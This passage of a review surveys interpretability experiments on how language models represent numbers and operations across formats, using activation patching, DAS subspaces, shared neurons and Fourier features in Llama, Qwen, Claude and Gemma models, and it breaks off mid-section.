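Patching activations between formats, for example from a word problem into a run on the same calculation in symbols, directly tests whether a model can use an activation from one format in another. Overlap counts and probes don't show this. If the patched run gives a sensible answer, the activations must mean the same thing in both formats. They might represent an operand, a result or an operation, depending on the layer and token position of the patch.

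### Repairing failed problems with neurons from another format

In July 2026, Naganna and colleagues used this method to study why a model can solve a calculation in one format and fail it in another. They wrote the same problems as symbols, Python code and word problems, and tested three base models. The answer was always a single token. These are the shares of 2,520 multiplications that each model got right:

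| Model | Symbols | Python code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

All three formats very probably used numerals. Naganna and colleagues chose these models because each has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, and the paper describes no arithmetic problems written with number words. The study therefore tests whether the text around "7" changes how a model calculates with it, but not whether the model represents "7" and "seven" in the same way.

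To decide where to look for neurons, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the answer at each layer and token position. In the 8B model, accuracy first exceeded 50% at the last token in layer 19 for all three formats. The researchers then searched for neurons only at the last token, in layers 16 to 31.

For each format and operation, they ranked the neurons on 100 problems that the model had solved. They replaced a neuron's activation with its activation on another problem and calculated

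effect = ½ × [(P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r)]

Here r is the correct answer, r′ is the answer to the other problem, and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the patch. If the patch doubles the probability of r′ and halves that of r, both terms equal 1, so the effect is 1. Attribution patching produced a shortlist of neurons, and exact patching then ranked them. For the shortlist, the researchers added one standard deviation to each neuron's mean effect. This favours neurons whose effect varies between problems, although the researchers say it favours consistent ones.

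They then took the top k neurons in each layer for each format and kept those on all three lists. The three-way overlap was highest when k was about 50 to 100 and fell as they included more neurons, so the formats overlap most in their highest-ranked neurons. For addition in the 8B model, the shared set contains 784 neurons, or about 49 per layer.

Two tests measured how much the model depends on the shared neurons. In the *keep-only* test, the researchers replaced the activations of all other neurons from layer 16 onwards with their averages. In the *knockout* test, they did this to the shared neurons instead. They scored each run by dividing the logit of the correct answer by the highest logit of any token. They rescaled this ratio so that the intact model scored 1 and a model with all its attention heads and neurons set to their averages scored 0.

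For addition and subtraction, the score with only the shared neurons approached the intact model's score when k was about 100 to 500. It rose more gradually for multiplication and division. Knocking out the shared neurons lowered the score rapidly, while knocking out the same number of random neurons had little effect.

A high score doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The ratio is 1 only when the correct answer has the highest logit, so if keeping only the shared neurons reduces the ratio to 0.95, the model answers wrongly. But if the ratio is 0.4 in the fully averaged model, the score is still (0.95 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.92.

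For the transfer experiment, Naganna and colleagues looked for pairs of operands that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. Suppose it solves a word problem about 44 and 22 but answers "44 + 22 =" with 56. They ran the word problem, saved the shared neurons' activations at the last token, and gave the same neurons those values in the failed run. They tested up to 600 such pairs in each direction and describe two directions in detail, both of which repair failed symbolic problems. In the 8B model, the patch corrected this share of the wrong answers:

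| Operation | From Python code | From word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Over 97% | Over 97% |
| Subtraction | Over 97% | Over 97% |
| Multiplication | 80–85% | 80–85% |
| Division | Varied, and fell at larger k | About 90% |

For addition and subtraction, the researchers reached these rates with a k of about 50. They suggest that repair from code became less effective for division because larger shared sets include neurons whose activation patterns are specific to code. They advise caution about all the division results because division answers are less varied. Patching the same number of random neurons repaired almost nothing. The researchers also define a mismatched control, in which the donor has different operands, but they discuss results only for the matched and random patches.

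### What the patch carries

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures arise mainly because a shared circuit is in the wrong state, not because models use different circuits for different formats. This would fit de Varda and colleagues' finding that models tend to fail on number-word problems when they make little use of the numeral circuit.

A repair rate above 97% is good evidence that the shared neurons' values have compatible meanings in both formats, which neuron overlap alone can't show. If the same neurons' values meant different things in the two formats, putting values from the word problem into the symbolic run would usually fail to repair it.

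However, the patch may carry only the result. The donor and base have the same operands, so the model would write 66 whether the patch supplied the 44, the 22 or the finished sum. A donor with different operands could distinguish these cases. If the word problem used 30 and 20 while the base remained "44 + 22 =", an output of 50 would mean the result had moved. An output of 52 or 64 would mean one operand had moved, and 66 would mean the patch had helped the model add its own numbers. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) uses this kind of design for ordinary sums. It patches the last token between problems with different sums and counts a success only if the model writes the donor's sum.

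The types of neuron involved also suggest that the patch mostly transfers the result. Naganna and colleagues labelled each neuron by the pattern it responds to, such as a range of operands or the remainder of a result. For symbolic addition in the 8B model, about 79% of the labels concern only the result. In the 1B model, only about 56% do, so the patch may also transfer some information about the operands.

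*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) illustrates that a result can be much easier to move than a number used to calculate it. It tested a *looped* model, which passes its activations through the same layers several times, on word problems of the form a + b − c. Replacing the activations in the answer's subspace with those from another problem made the model write the other problem's digit in 90% of pairs. The same replacement in the subspace for the intermediate sum a + b succeeded in 1.7%. The model may still use the intermediate sum, because the tested subspace may be the wrong one. The paper calls the result unclear when it compares this subspace only with a random one.

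Even if the shared neurons carry the result in a common code, a repair doesn't show why the symbolic run failed. An attention head in layer 10 might have copied the wrong operand, or the model might use a different circuit to combine operands in the symbolic format. A late patch that supplies the correct result would repair the run in either case. Naganna and colleagues cite earlier work in which the attention heads that carry operands to the last token in simple arithmetic prompts were not enough for word problems or code. They didn't intervene on these heads in their own experiments, so they can't rule out distinct circuits before layer 16.

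Random neurons are also a weak control, because most of them have little effect on arithmetic in any format. A better control would patch neurons that rank highly for word problems but not for symbols. If patching those neurons repaired just as many failures, the repairs would be weak evidence that the shared set has a special role.

Finally, the researchers checked whether a shared neuron responds to the same kinds of pattern in every format. In the 8B model, 54% of the shared addition neurons had exactly the same types of label in all three formats, compared with 20–25% for the other operations. After random shuffling, the averages were 1–5%. But the label types leave out the specific numbers, so a neuron that responds to first operands from 100 to 150 in symbols and from 600 to 650 in code would count as consistent.

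### Moving an operation without its numbers

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, examined what information a patch transfers at each layer. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the working that a model writes before its answer.) They distinguish between identifying the calculation a story requires and doing that calculation. On a set of school maths problems, writing out their working helped four models mostly with doing the calculation. Accuracy at evaluating a given expression rose by 59 percentage points on average, while accuracy at turning a story into an algebraic expression rose by only 7.

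To study these steps inside a model, Cheng and colleagues wrote 3,600 short word problems with whole numbers up to 50. In one experiment, the donor was a problem that calls for 5 + 3 and the base was one that calls for 11 − 7. They replaced the activation at the last token, one layer at a time. There were three outputs to watch:

| Output | What the patch moved |
|---|---|
| 18 | Only the operation: the base computed 11 + 7 |
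| 8 | The donor's whole calculation or its result |
| 4 | Nothing that affects the answer |

In the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, patching began to make 18 more likely at layer 13, and the probability of 18 was highest at layer 14. From layer 15, patching began to transfer the donor's operands as well as its operation, so 18 became less likely and 8 more likely. By layer 18, where the MLPs start to compute the answer, the model was almost certain to write 8.

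Naganna and colleagues made their repairs by patching neurons in layers 16 to 31 of the base version of the same model. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a patch at layer 18 or later was enough to impose the donor's answer. That patch replaced the whole activation rather than selected neurons, so the comparison isn't exact, but the repairs likely supplied a result that the donor had already calculated or nearly calculated. Repeating the repairs with patches in only layers 16 and 17 would show whether information from those earlier layers is enough.

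The second experiment by Cheng and colleagues used donor problems without numbers. For example, someone has x apples and gives away y, and the model has to write "x − y". The base was an ordinary problem that calls for 5 + 3. If only the subtraction moved from the donor to the base, the model should write 2, the result of 5 − 3.

Patching from layer 13 onwards made 2 more likely and 8 less likely. The effect peaked at layer 15, where 2 became more likely than 8, and then declined. It was nearly the same when the donor prompt contained an unrelated story. Patching could also move multiplication and division into an addition problem. The peak may come a layer later than in the first experiment because a donor prompt with letters contains no numbers that patching could transfer at layer 15.

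Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B gave similar results, though in later layers. The operation appeared at the last token around layers 18 to 20 in the 7B model and 29 to 32 in the 14B model. Cheng and colleagues report average log-probabilities rather than the share of problems whose answer changed, so their results can't be compared directly with repair rates or IIA scores.

The model can output 2 only by applying the subtraction from a problem with letters to the 5 and 3 of a problem with numerals, because 2 is not the answer to either problem. The model must therefore represent the operation in a form that doesn't depend on particular operands. But the experiment doesn't test whether the two problems share a number code, because it moves no numbers between them.

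The results also show why it is hard to move only an operand by patching the last token. In these models, the operation reaches that position before the operands do, so a patch that carries the donor's 5 and 3 also carries the donor's addition operation.

### Moving the operands of a word problem

One way to avoid this difficulty is to use the same operation in both problems. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) does this with Llama 3.3 70B, an 80-layer model, by pairing versions of the same word problem that differ only in their numbers.

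First they replaced the activations at every token of the question. They measured how far this moved the log-probability of the base's correct answer towards its value in the donor run, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (the donor value). The effect was 0.62 at layer 39 but 0.26 at layer 40. After layer 40, replacing the question's activations has less effect because later positions already hold information about the operands.

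Patching only the last position before the answer had the opposite pattern, with the effect rising from 0.12 at layer 39 to 0.48 at layer 40. When Qu and Gomes patched only the output of the attention heads, the effect was 0.32 at layer 40 and returned to zero in the next layer. The operands therefore seem to arrive at the last position largely through attention in a single layer.

This patch probably moves the operands, not the result, because at layer 40 a probe could detect the operands with 77% accuracy but was still at chance for the final answer. However, the score only measures changes in the probability of the base's answer. A patch could lower that probability by damaging the calculation, so the score alone doesn't show that the model calculated correctly with the donor's numbers.

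School maths problems sometimes mix numerals with number words. In an example Qu and Gomes give, ducks lay "16" eggs a day, and their owner eats "three" and bakes with "four". A model has to combine numbers in both formats to solve this problem, which makes it well suited to a swap between them. Qu and Gomes don't compare the formats, but an experimenter could replace the activation at "three" with one from the numeral "5" and check whether the model answers as if the owner ate five eggs.

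### Moving the meaning of a word between languages

Researchers have made more direct swaps between languages, but with ordinary nouns. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, gave Llama 2 7B five examples of translated words, followed by a new word to translate. In one illustration, the donor prompt asks for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the base prompt asks for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They patched the last token at one layer at a time, with these results:

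| Layer patched | Likely output | What the patch moved |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese | Nothing that affects the answer |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian | The output language |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian | The output language and the concept |

The model seems to determine the output language before it uses the word's meaning, much as Llama 3 8B determines the operation before it uses the operands. Patching the last token never produced "book" in Chinese, the output expected if the patch moved the concept without the language.

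Dumas and colleagues obtained that output by moving the patch to the last token of the word being translated. They replaced the activations there from a chosen layer up to the final one. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model assigned a high probability to "book" in Chinese. A concept the model had read in German could therefore enter a translation from French.

This result leaves two explanations. The model might represent the concept in the same way in every language, or it might have a separate code for "book" in German that it can translate into Chinese. To distinguish them, the researchers averaged the concept's activations over several languages. Suppose each activation is the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language. The average over k languages is then

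average = z(concept) + (1/k) × [z(language 1) + … + z(language k)]

If languages share one code for a concept, averaging activations across languages keeps that code intact and blends only the language-specific parts. If each language has its own code for the concept, the average blends several codes, and the model should translate less well.

When Dumas and colleagues averaged activations from prompts whose input words were in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, the probability of the correct Chinese word increased. Averaging over five prompts with the same pair of languages did not increase it, so the gain doesn't come just from averaging out noise between prompts. The researchers found the same improvement in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, which was trained to be multilingual.

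The increase is harder to interpret because Chinese is both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer. Part of the increase might come from the model copying the Chinese word, which would not require a shared concept. Copying can't explain the earlier success with German alone, though.

The researchers also inserted the averaged activations into a prompt that asks for a dictionary definition. The resulting definitions were about as close to the reference definitions as those the model wrote when it was given the word itself, or closer. The activation therefore carries enough of the concept's meaning to describe it as well as to select a translation.

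Number words were almost certainly not among the concepts, which Dumas and colleagues chose from a list of 200 "picturable" words, such as "apple" and "ant", in Basic English, a simplified vocabulary. Even a successful experiment with number words would test less than arithmetic does. A model could translate "seven" into "siete" by matching the two words, without representing that seven is two more than five.

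Later studies have extended the method, but not to numbers. *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) used the same word dataset to compare languages such as Hindi and Tamil in their own scripts and in Roman letters, and reports that models encode concepts similarly in both. Arithmetic accuracy, by contrast, drops sharply when digits change script, but translating a noun is much easier than arithmetic. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) patched only certain attention heads between translation prompts, for example from Spanish–Italian into Japanese–Chinese. The effect varied with the languages.

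### Operand swaps between numerals and number words

The missing experiment would replace the activation for "5" in "5 + 4 =" with the activation for "seven" from "seven plus three equals", then check whether the model answers 11. A limited search of preprints in October 2026 found no study that makes this kind of swap between a numeral and a number word, or between number words in two languages, whether by replacing the whole activation or only the part in a learned subspace.

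Perhaps the closest experiment is one by Wu and colleagues, in which steering with a direction computed from English text changed the model's output on an addition problem written in numerals. That direction concerned a number the model was about to write, not an operand it had read. Wu and colleagues recognise a related problem in their experiment with colours in images, where inserting the vector for a colour word may make the model write that word without making it "see" the colour. They therefore counted a success only if the model also correctly named the image's other colour.

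*Beyond Language* (2026) moves activations from English prose into mathematical notation, but it doesn't test a particular number. It replaces the whole activation at the last token and compares the model's ten most likely next tokens with those from an unpatched run. On average, 65–73% of these tokens were the same in both runs. A patch with no effect would score 100%, so a high score can mean either that the formats are compatible or that the patched position contained little relevant information. The overlap was greatest in the early layers, where the last token may not yet contain much about the problem. The paper calls the intervention coarse.

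Other studies make more specific swaps but don't cross this boundary. Feucht and colleagues move numbers between problems about months and ordinary sums, while Juan and colleagues move results between text and images. Changing a number precisely is difficult even among numerals. Zhu and colleagues tried to shift a number by adding a vector along the direction their probe had found, but the model kept predicting the original number. They suggest that the shift might have to be a rotation, because addition can move the activation outside the region that the model normally uses for numbers.

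The patch that Dumas and colleagues used for nouns could be adapted to numbers. An experimenter would replace the activations at "5" with those at "siete" from a chosen layer up to the last, so that attention at those layers could no longer carry the 5 to later tokens. To patch only a subspace, the experimenter would learn the directions for an operand from numeral problems alone, then swap the coordinates along those directions.

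The best layer to patch may differ between formats. A model can recognise "44" from a single token, but it has to combine several tokens to represent "forty-four", so that representation may form only in a later layer. Patching from layer 5 to layer 5 could therefore fail even if both formats eventually used the same representation. Testing different combinations of donor and base layers would reveal this.

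Models' low accuracy with number words is another obstacle. The experimenter would first have to check that the model solves both the donor and base problems, which could exclude most Italian examples in the models that de Varda and colleagues tested. Single-digit sums would be a sensible place to start, because "seven" and "siete" are short words and the predicted answer, 11, is easy to distinguish from the answer to either problem.

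## Months, weekdays and hours computed by ordinary addition

In May 2026, Feucht and colleagues reported that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. They tested this by moving sums between questions about months and ordinary additions. The questions use number words and the additions use numerals, so the study also bears on whether the two formats share a number code.

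### Going around the year or adding

Besides months, the study covers weekdays ("What day is three days after Friday?"), times on the 24-hour clock ("It is now 13:00. What time will it be in four hours?") and additions of numbers from 1 to 100, such as "6 + 8 =". The number of months, days or hours to add is the *offset*. It is always written as a word and goes up to two full cycles ("twenty-four" for months).

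A model could find the month six months after August by rotating around a circle, without adding month numbers. Llama's activations at the names of the months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. If the months were spaced exactly 30 degrees apart, with January at 30 degrees, August would be at 240 degrees. Moving forward six months adds 180 degrees, giving 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or February. Small transformers trained only on addition with remainders use periodic codes of this kind, so it was reasonable to expect Llama to use rotation too. Alternatively, the model could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then work out that month 14 is February.

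Both methods give the same answer, but they should lead to different mistakes. In a rotation, passing December is no harder than any other step. Llama answered all the month questions correctly when the sum was 12 or less, 68% when it was between 13 and 24, and 31% when it was between 25 and 36. This pattern fits ordinary addition better, although the model may also have seen fewer questions in training that run past December.

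### Where the model combines the inputs

Feucht and colleagues used DAS to find three subspaces at the last token of the prompt, one each for the starting month, the offset and the answer. For example, if the donor is "six months after October" and the base is "two months after April", replacing the base's starting month with the donor's should make the model answer December, two months after October. They trained separate subspaces for each task, using only prompts that the model answered correctly.

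These are the IIA scores on new pairs of prompts at layer 18. The subspaces for the two inputs come from just before the layer's MLP, and those for the answer from just after it:

| Task | Starting point or first operand | Offset or second operand | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

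Each subspace has 8 to 16 dimensions, out of 4,096. After the MLP in layer 18, the score for the starting month falls by about 80 percentage points and the answer becomes easy to swap, so this MLP seems to combine the two inputs in all four tasks. In ordinary additions, the operands are harder to swap separately, possibly because the model has already begun to combine them by this point.

The researchers also probed for the circle of months and found it at the month's own token in many layers. But at the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the answer's subspace appears. The probes searched only the five main directions of variation, so they could have missed a weaker circle. Still, the result does not support the idea that layer 18 rotates one month into another.

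### Moving sums into month questions and back

If the model computes 14 before converting it to February, a 14 taken from an ordinary addition should also produce February. Feucht and colleagues therefore used "6 + 8 =" as the donor and a month question as the base. They swapped the coordinates in a subspace that combined the answer directions for both tasks. At layer 18, this produced the predicted month, weekday or hour at least 40% of the time. For months, the success rate was close to the model's accuracy on ordinary questions with the same range of sums. The patch did not make the model write "14" in a month question, so the later layers converted the patched sum as they would have converted a sum computed for the month question itself.

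The reverse patch copied activations from the month questions into "a + b =" prompts. A patch from "six months after August" should make the model write 14 (6 + 8), whatever a and b are. The model wrote the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct, and the patch never made a month more likely.

"Two months after January" and "three months after December" both lead to March, but their sums are 3 and 15. When the researchers patched activations from questions like these into additions, the model wrote numbers that matched the different sums. If it had rotated straight to March, there would be no reason to expect its activations at this point to preserve the difference.

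The match must come from an intermediate value rather than a shared output token, because the donor run is about to output a month and the base run a number. The same patch is less informative for hours, since their answers are also numbers.

### Correct sums behind wrong answers

Llama gives the wrong month for "twenty months after October". But when Feucht and colleagues patched activations from such questions into addition prompts, 63% of the interventions revealed the correct sum, which is 30 for this question (10 + 20). They conclude that for many month questions, the model can compute the sum but has trouble converting it to a month.

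A follow-up study makes this explanation less certain. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used the same model and task but extended the offsets to 95, which reduced the model's accuracy to 36.3%. They then trained a small set of additional weights in one MLP at a time, using only questions with sums up to 24. Training in layer 14 or earlier also fixed nearly all the errors on sums from 25 to 36. Training in later layers hardly helped, which is surprising if the main problem is a conversion that happens after layer 18.

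The two results are compatible if the sum at layer 18 is clear enough to answer an addition prompt but too noisy to convert to a month. Training an early layer could then help by making the sum clearer. In the trained models, the circles of Fourier features for the sum did become sharper.

But sharper circles alone do not explain the improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied the sharpened circles for the month and offset from a trained model into the original one, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. They recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most. So training must also have changed something important outside the circles for the two inputs.

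Even so, training the model only to sharpen these circles, without giving it any correct answers, could improve its accuracy. The best version trained this way reached 73.3%, about the same as the best version trained on the answers. The same training with random planes lowered accuracy to 28.4%. The circles are therefore connected to the model's ability to answer, even though copying them alone has almost no effect.

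### Steering months with directions learned from addition

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on additions such as "6 + 8 =" to predict the Fourier features of the sum. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When the researchers applied the same probes to questions about months, weekdays and hours, they also found circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. These periods suit decimal numbers, whereas the natural periods of the three tasks are 12, 7 and 24.

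To test whether the model uses these circles, they changed the sum that the circles encode. "Four months after March" has a sum of 7, which leads to July. On the circle of period 10, 7 is at 252 degrees and 6 is at 216 degrees. Moving the activation to the position of 6 on every selected circle should make the model answer June. If r is the activation's original distance from the centre of a circle, the new coordinates are

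10r × (cos(2πn′/T), sin(2πn′/T))

where n′ is the new sum and T is the circle's period. On average, this shifted the output towards the intended answer in all four tasks. Individual prompts varied a lot, however. Steering mostly failed for "three months after January" but worked for most targets with "seven months after January".

The factor of 10 is a serious limitation because it moves the activation to ten times its original distance from the centre. A change this large could alter the answer even if a circle of the usual size contributes little. Feucht and colleagues suggest that these features alone may not fully override the computation in later layers. Goodfire, the research company behind the study, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for the same reason in its post *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The swaps between prompts are better evidence that the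 tasks share a representation, because they use values from real runs without amplifying them. Fourier directions also seem to play a weaker role in Gemma 4 12B, which the next section discusses.

It is also unclear which number the model uses for each weekday. When the researchers counted Monday as 1 and patched weekday questions into additions, the answers were 4 higher than expected, as if Monday were 5. Yet steering worked best when they counted Saturday as 0. They do not claim to understand this numbering.

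The two numberings agree in their last digit. If Monday is 5, the following Saturday is 10, Sunday is 11, and the next Monday to Friday are 12 to 16. Their last digits run from 0 to 6, the same as when Saturday is counted as 0. This fits the periods used for steering weekdays, 2, 5 and 10, which all ignore the tens digit.

### The +100 echo

When Feucht and colleagues patched "six months after August" into an addition, both "14" and "114" became more likely, and sometimes "114" was more likely than "14". The same happened with weekdays and hours.

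Fourier features can account for this. Adding 100 to a number n changes its angle on a circle of period T to

2π(n + 100)/T = 2πn/T + 2π × (100/T)

Adding 100 to a number moves it 50, 20, 10, 5, 2 and 1 turns around the circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These are all whole turns, so 14 and 114 are at the same angle on every circle, and a model that had only these six circles could not tell them apart. It could still tell 14 from 24 or 64, because each of those is at a different angle from 14 on at least one circle.

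The researchers suggest that the model never needs to represent the hundreds digit in questions about months, weekdays or hours, because the sums are small. The largest possible sums are 36 for months, 21 for weekdays and 71 or 72 for hours, depending on whether midnight counts as 0 or 24. They note that this agrees with their finding that long periods are unimportant in these tasks.

A stronger circle of period 100 would not remove the echo, because 14 and 114 also share a position on that circle. To distinguish them, the model needs other information, such as a period that doesn't divide 100 or a component that grows with the size of the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that GPT-J represents both size and digit length. Its two-digit numbers lie close to a line along the main direction of variation, but three-digit numbers seem to have a different representation. If a month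 question doesn't supply this kind of information, the sum patched into an addition prompt could stand for either 14 or 114.

The missing hundreds digit might also come from the base. An addition such as "80 + 70 =" has a sum above 100, and some trace of this could remain outside the swapped subspace. If so, the echo should be strongest when the base's sum is above 100. Grouping the results by the size of that sum could test this.

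### Twenty-eight neurons for four tasks

To find the neurons that compute the sum, Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in the layer 18 MLP that write into the answer subspaces. They calculated how much of a neuron's output vector d lies in such a subspace, using its matrix R:

ω = |Rᵀd| / |d|

The score is 1 if the vector lies entirely inside the subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. For addition, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in that MLP, scored above 0.4, a threshold the researchers chose by eye. The same threshold selects 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of these are among the 28 for addition.

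The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron in the period-10 group, for instance, has similar activations for sums of 4, 14 and 24, and writes to the circle of period 10. Each neuron in a group contributes a vector, and the vectors add up to one that points roughly to the sum's position on the group's circle.

The model can therefore work out the sum on several circles at once. Goodfire gives the example of 6 + 8. On the circle of period 5, the operands are at positions 1 and 3, which add up to 4. On the circle of period 10, they are at 6 and 8, which add up to 14, or position 4. On the circle of period 2, both are at 0, so the sum is also at 0. These are the positions of 14 on the three circles.

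The group with period 2 has only two neurons, which distinguish odd sums from even ones. Setting both to zero made the model give more probability to the answers on either side of the correct one, such as January and March when the correct answer is February. The other circles still indicated roughly where the sum was, but the model became less certain whether it was odd or even.

In a larger test, they either set all 28 neurons to zero or kept only these 28 and set the rest of the layer 18 MLP to zero. The table gives the resulting accuracy, with offsets of up to one cycle:

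| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 neurons kept | The 28 neurons removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

These few neurons therefore account for most of this MLP's contribution to all four tasks. But the rest of the model was intact in both tests, so they are not enough for addition by themselves. The model also stays well above chance without them, so it has other ways to reach some of the answers. When the researchers kept only the 28, most of the new mistakes in addition involved two large operands. The researchers suspect that their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

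The neurons also matter when the questions are worded differently. For example, the researchers asked what day it will be "in three days" instead of "three days after Friday". Accuracy on this version was 95% in the intact model, 98% with only the 28 neurons and 50% without them. The intact model did much worse on some other wordings, so they are a weaker test.

### From "six" to 14

The patch from months into additions works across number formats. The model adds the number word "six" to August, and when the resulting sum is patched into a prompt written entirely in numerals, the model can output "14". The researchers did not fit a rotation between the two tasks before the swap, so the sums must lie along largely the same directions and have compatible values in both. However, the swapped subspace combined directions learned from both tasks, so this is not quite direct reuse.

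Because the patch moves a sum, it leaves open whether "six" and "6" have the same representation before the addition.

In an appendix, Feucht and colleagues measured the angles between the subspaces they had learned for different tasks and averaged their cosines. The average is 1 if one subspace lies inside the other and 0 if the two are perpendicular. Just before the MLP in layer 18, the starting-point subspaces of different tasks overlapped far more than random subspaces would, and so did the offset subspaces. The number-word offset in "six months after August" and the second operand in "8 + 6 =" may therefore share directions. But the same number could have different coordinates in the two tasks even if the subspaces were identical, so the overlap does not show that one operand could replace the other.

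The 28 neurons provide mixed evidence on this point. Each neuron in this model computes two values from the residual stream, using separate fixed weights for each, and its activation is their product. For hours, 17 of the neurons take one value mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the offset. In one of these neurons, the first value is high when the hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is high when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. For ordinary additions, all 28 neurons use both operands for both values. The neurons can therefore produce similar sums in the two tasks even though they receive the inputs in somewhat different forms.

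Patching at an earlier layer comes closer to testing the operands. When the researchers moved activations from hour questions into additions at layer 16, the model often wrote the expected sum, even though the main computation seems to happen in layer 18. They take this to suggest that the hour inputs transfer well to addition, possibly because the starting time is a numeral. But the offset in these questions is a number word, so if the patch moved both inputs, the model must have been able to add a number it first read as a word in a numeral problem. Alternatively, the sum may have already begun to form by layer 16.

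To settle this, an experimenter could replace the 4 in "5 + 4 =" with only the offset from "six months after August" and check whether the model answers 11. Repeating the experiment with "6 months after August" would separate the effect of the number word from that of the question about months. Such a swap would be difficult at layer 18, even between two numeral problems, given the low IIA scores for individual operands in additions.

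All these experiments used one model and only questions that count forwards. The researchers did not test questions such as "What month is four months before July?", which would show whether subtraction uses the same neurons.

### Addition features in other kinds of text

Earlier evidence that a language model reuses its machinery for addition came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Haiku using a second, more interpretable model that approximates Haiku's MLPs. The second model consists of *features*, units that often correspond to a recognisable property of the text. In "36+59=", one feature responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5.

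The same feature is active in text that contains no explicit addition. In a table of astronomical observations, it is active when a period starts at minute 6 and earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number should be about 45. It is also active in a table of costs that rise by a fixed amount, and in citations of academic journals. For example, the model can work out that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995 by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began.

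Lindsey and colleagues tested the last example by intervening on the original model. They replaced the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 with one for two numbers ending in 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. They did not report similar swaps for the two tables, so the only evidence for those is that the feature is active.

The model can also use these features for an intermediate result. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9" and also activate features that help the model reach 27. This resembles the month questions, where Llama computes 14 but has to write "February". The researchers caution that their examples are cases where their method worked, and that it gives them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

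The numbers written in these examples are all numerals, so the study does not compare "6" with "six". But the citation of *Polymer* does not include 1959, so the model has to supply that year from stored information about the journal. The same addition feature can therefore combine a number in the text with one retrieved from memory.

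## One number reached by text or image, addition or subtraction

A model can reach 52 by adding 17 and 35 or by subtracting 39 from 91, and a model that accepts images can read either problem as text or from a picture. In October 2026, Juan and colleagues tested whether Google's Gemma 4 12B represents 52 the same way in all four cases. They learned a causal subspace for the result in each case, then measured how well it worked in the others. They tested each subspace both unchanged and after a rotation, to distinguish shared directions from shared geometry.

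### Four conditions and four subspaces

The conditions are text addition, text subtraction, image addition and image subtraction. Operands and results are whole numbers from 0 to 99, which allows 5,050 problems for each operation. In the text conditions, a prompt might be "Output ONLY a number. 10 - 6 =". In the image conditions, the model gets the same instruction with a picture of the problem in black type on a white background. The researchers switched off the model's written reasoning and compared text with images only on problems that the model solved in both formats.

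Gemma processes text and images in the same residual stream, so researchers can test whether directions learned from text also work on images. Juan and colleagues intervened at layer 43 of 48, at the last token before the answer. This token has the same role in every condition, whereas an operand such as the "6" in "10 - 6" has its own token in text but no exact counterpart in a picture. Probes can read the result well from about layer 35 onward, so the intervention changes the model's representation of the result rather than the operands.

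For each condition, the researchers used DAS to learn a subspace of 22 dimensions. They had tried 16, 22 and 32, and 22 was the smallest number that kept at least 90% of the effect of 32 in every condition. When they swapped the coordinates in these subspaces, the model wrote the donor's complete result this often:

| Condition | IIA |
|---|---|
| Text addition | 83.1% |
| Text subtraction | 86.2% |
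| Image addition | 74.7% |
| Image subtraction | 69.3% |

Because these scores differ, a raw IIA would make any subspace look worse on images than on text. Juan and colleagues therefore report a normalised *recovery*:

recovery = (reused − random) / (own − random)

Here "own" is the IIA of the subspace learned in the condition under test, "reused" is the IIA of a subspace learned in another condition, and "random" is the IIA of a random 22-dimensional subspace. For example, if own were 80%, reused 50% and random 5%, the recovery would be (50 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 60%. At 100% recovery, the reused subspace works as well as the condition's own, but some swaps may still fail.

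### Reusing a subspace unchanged

In direct reuse, the researchers might, for example, swap results between two pictures of additions, using directions they had learned from additions in text.

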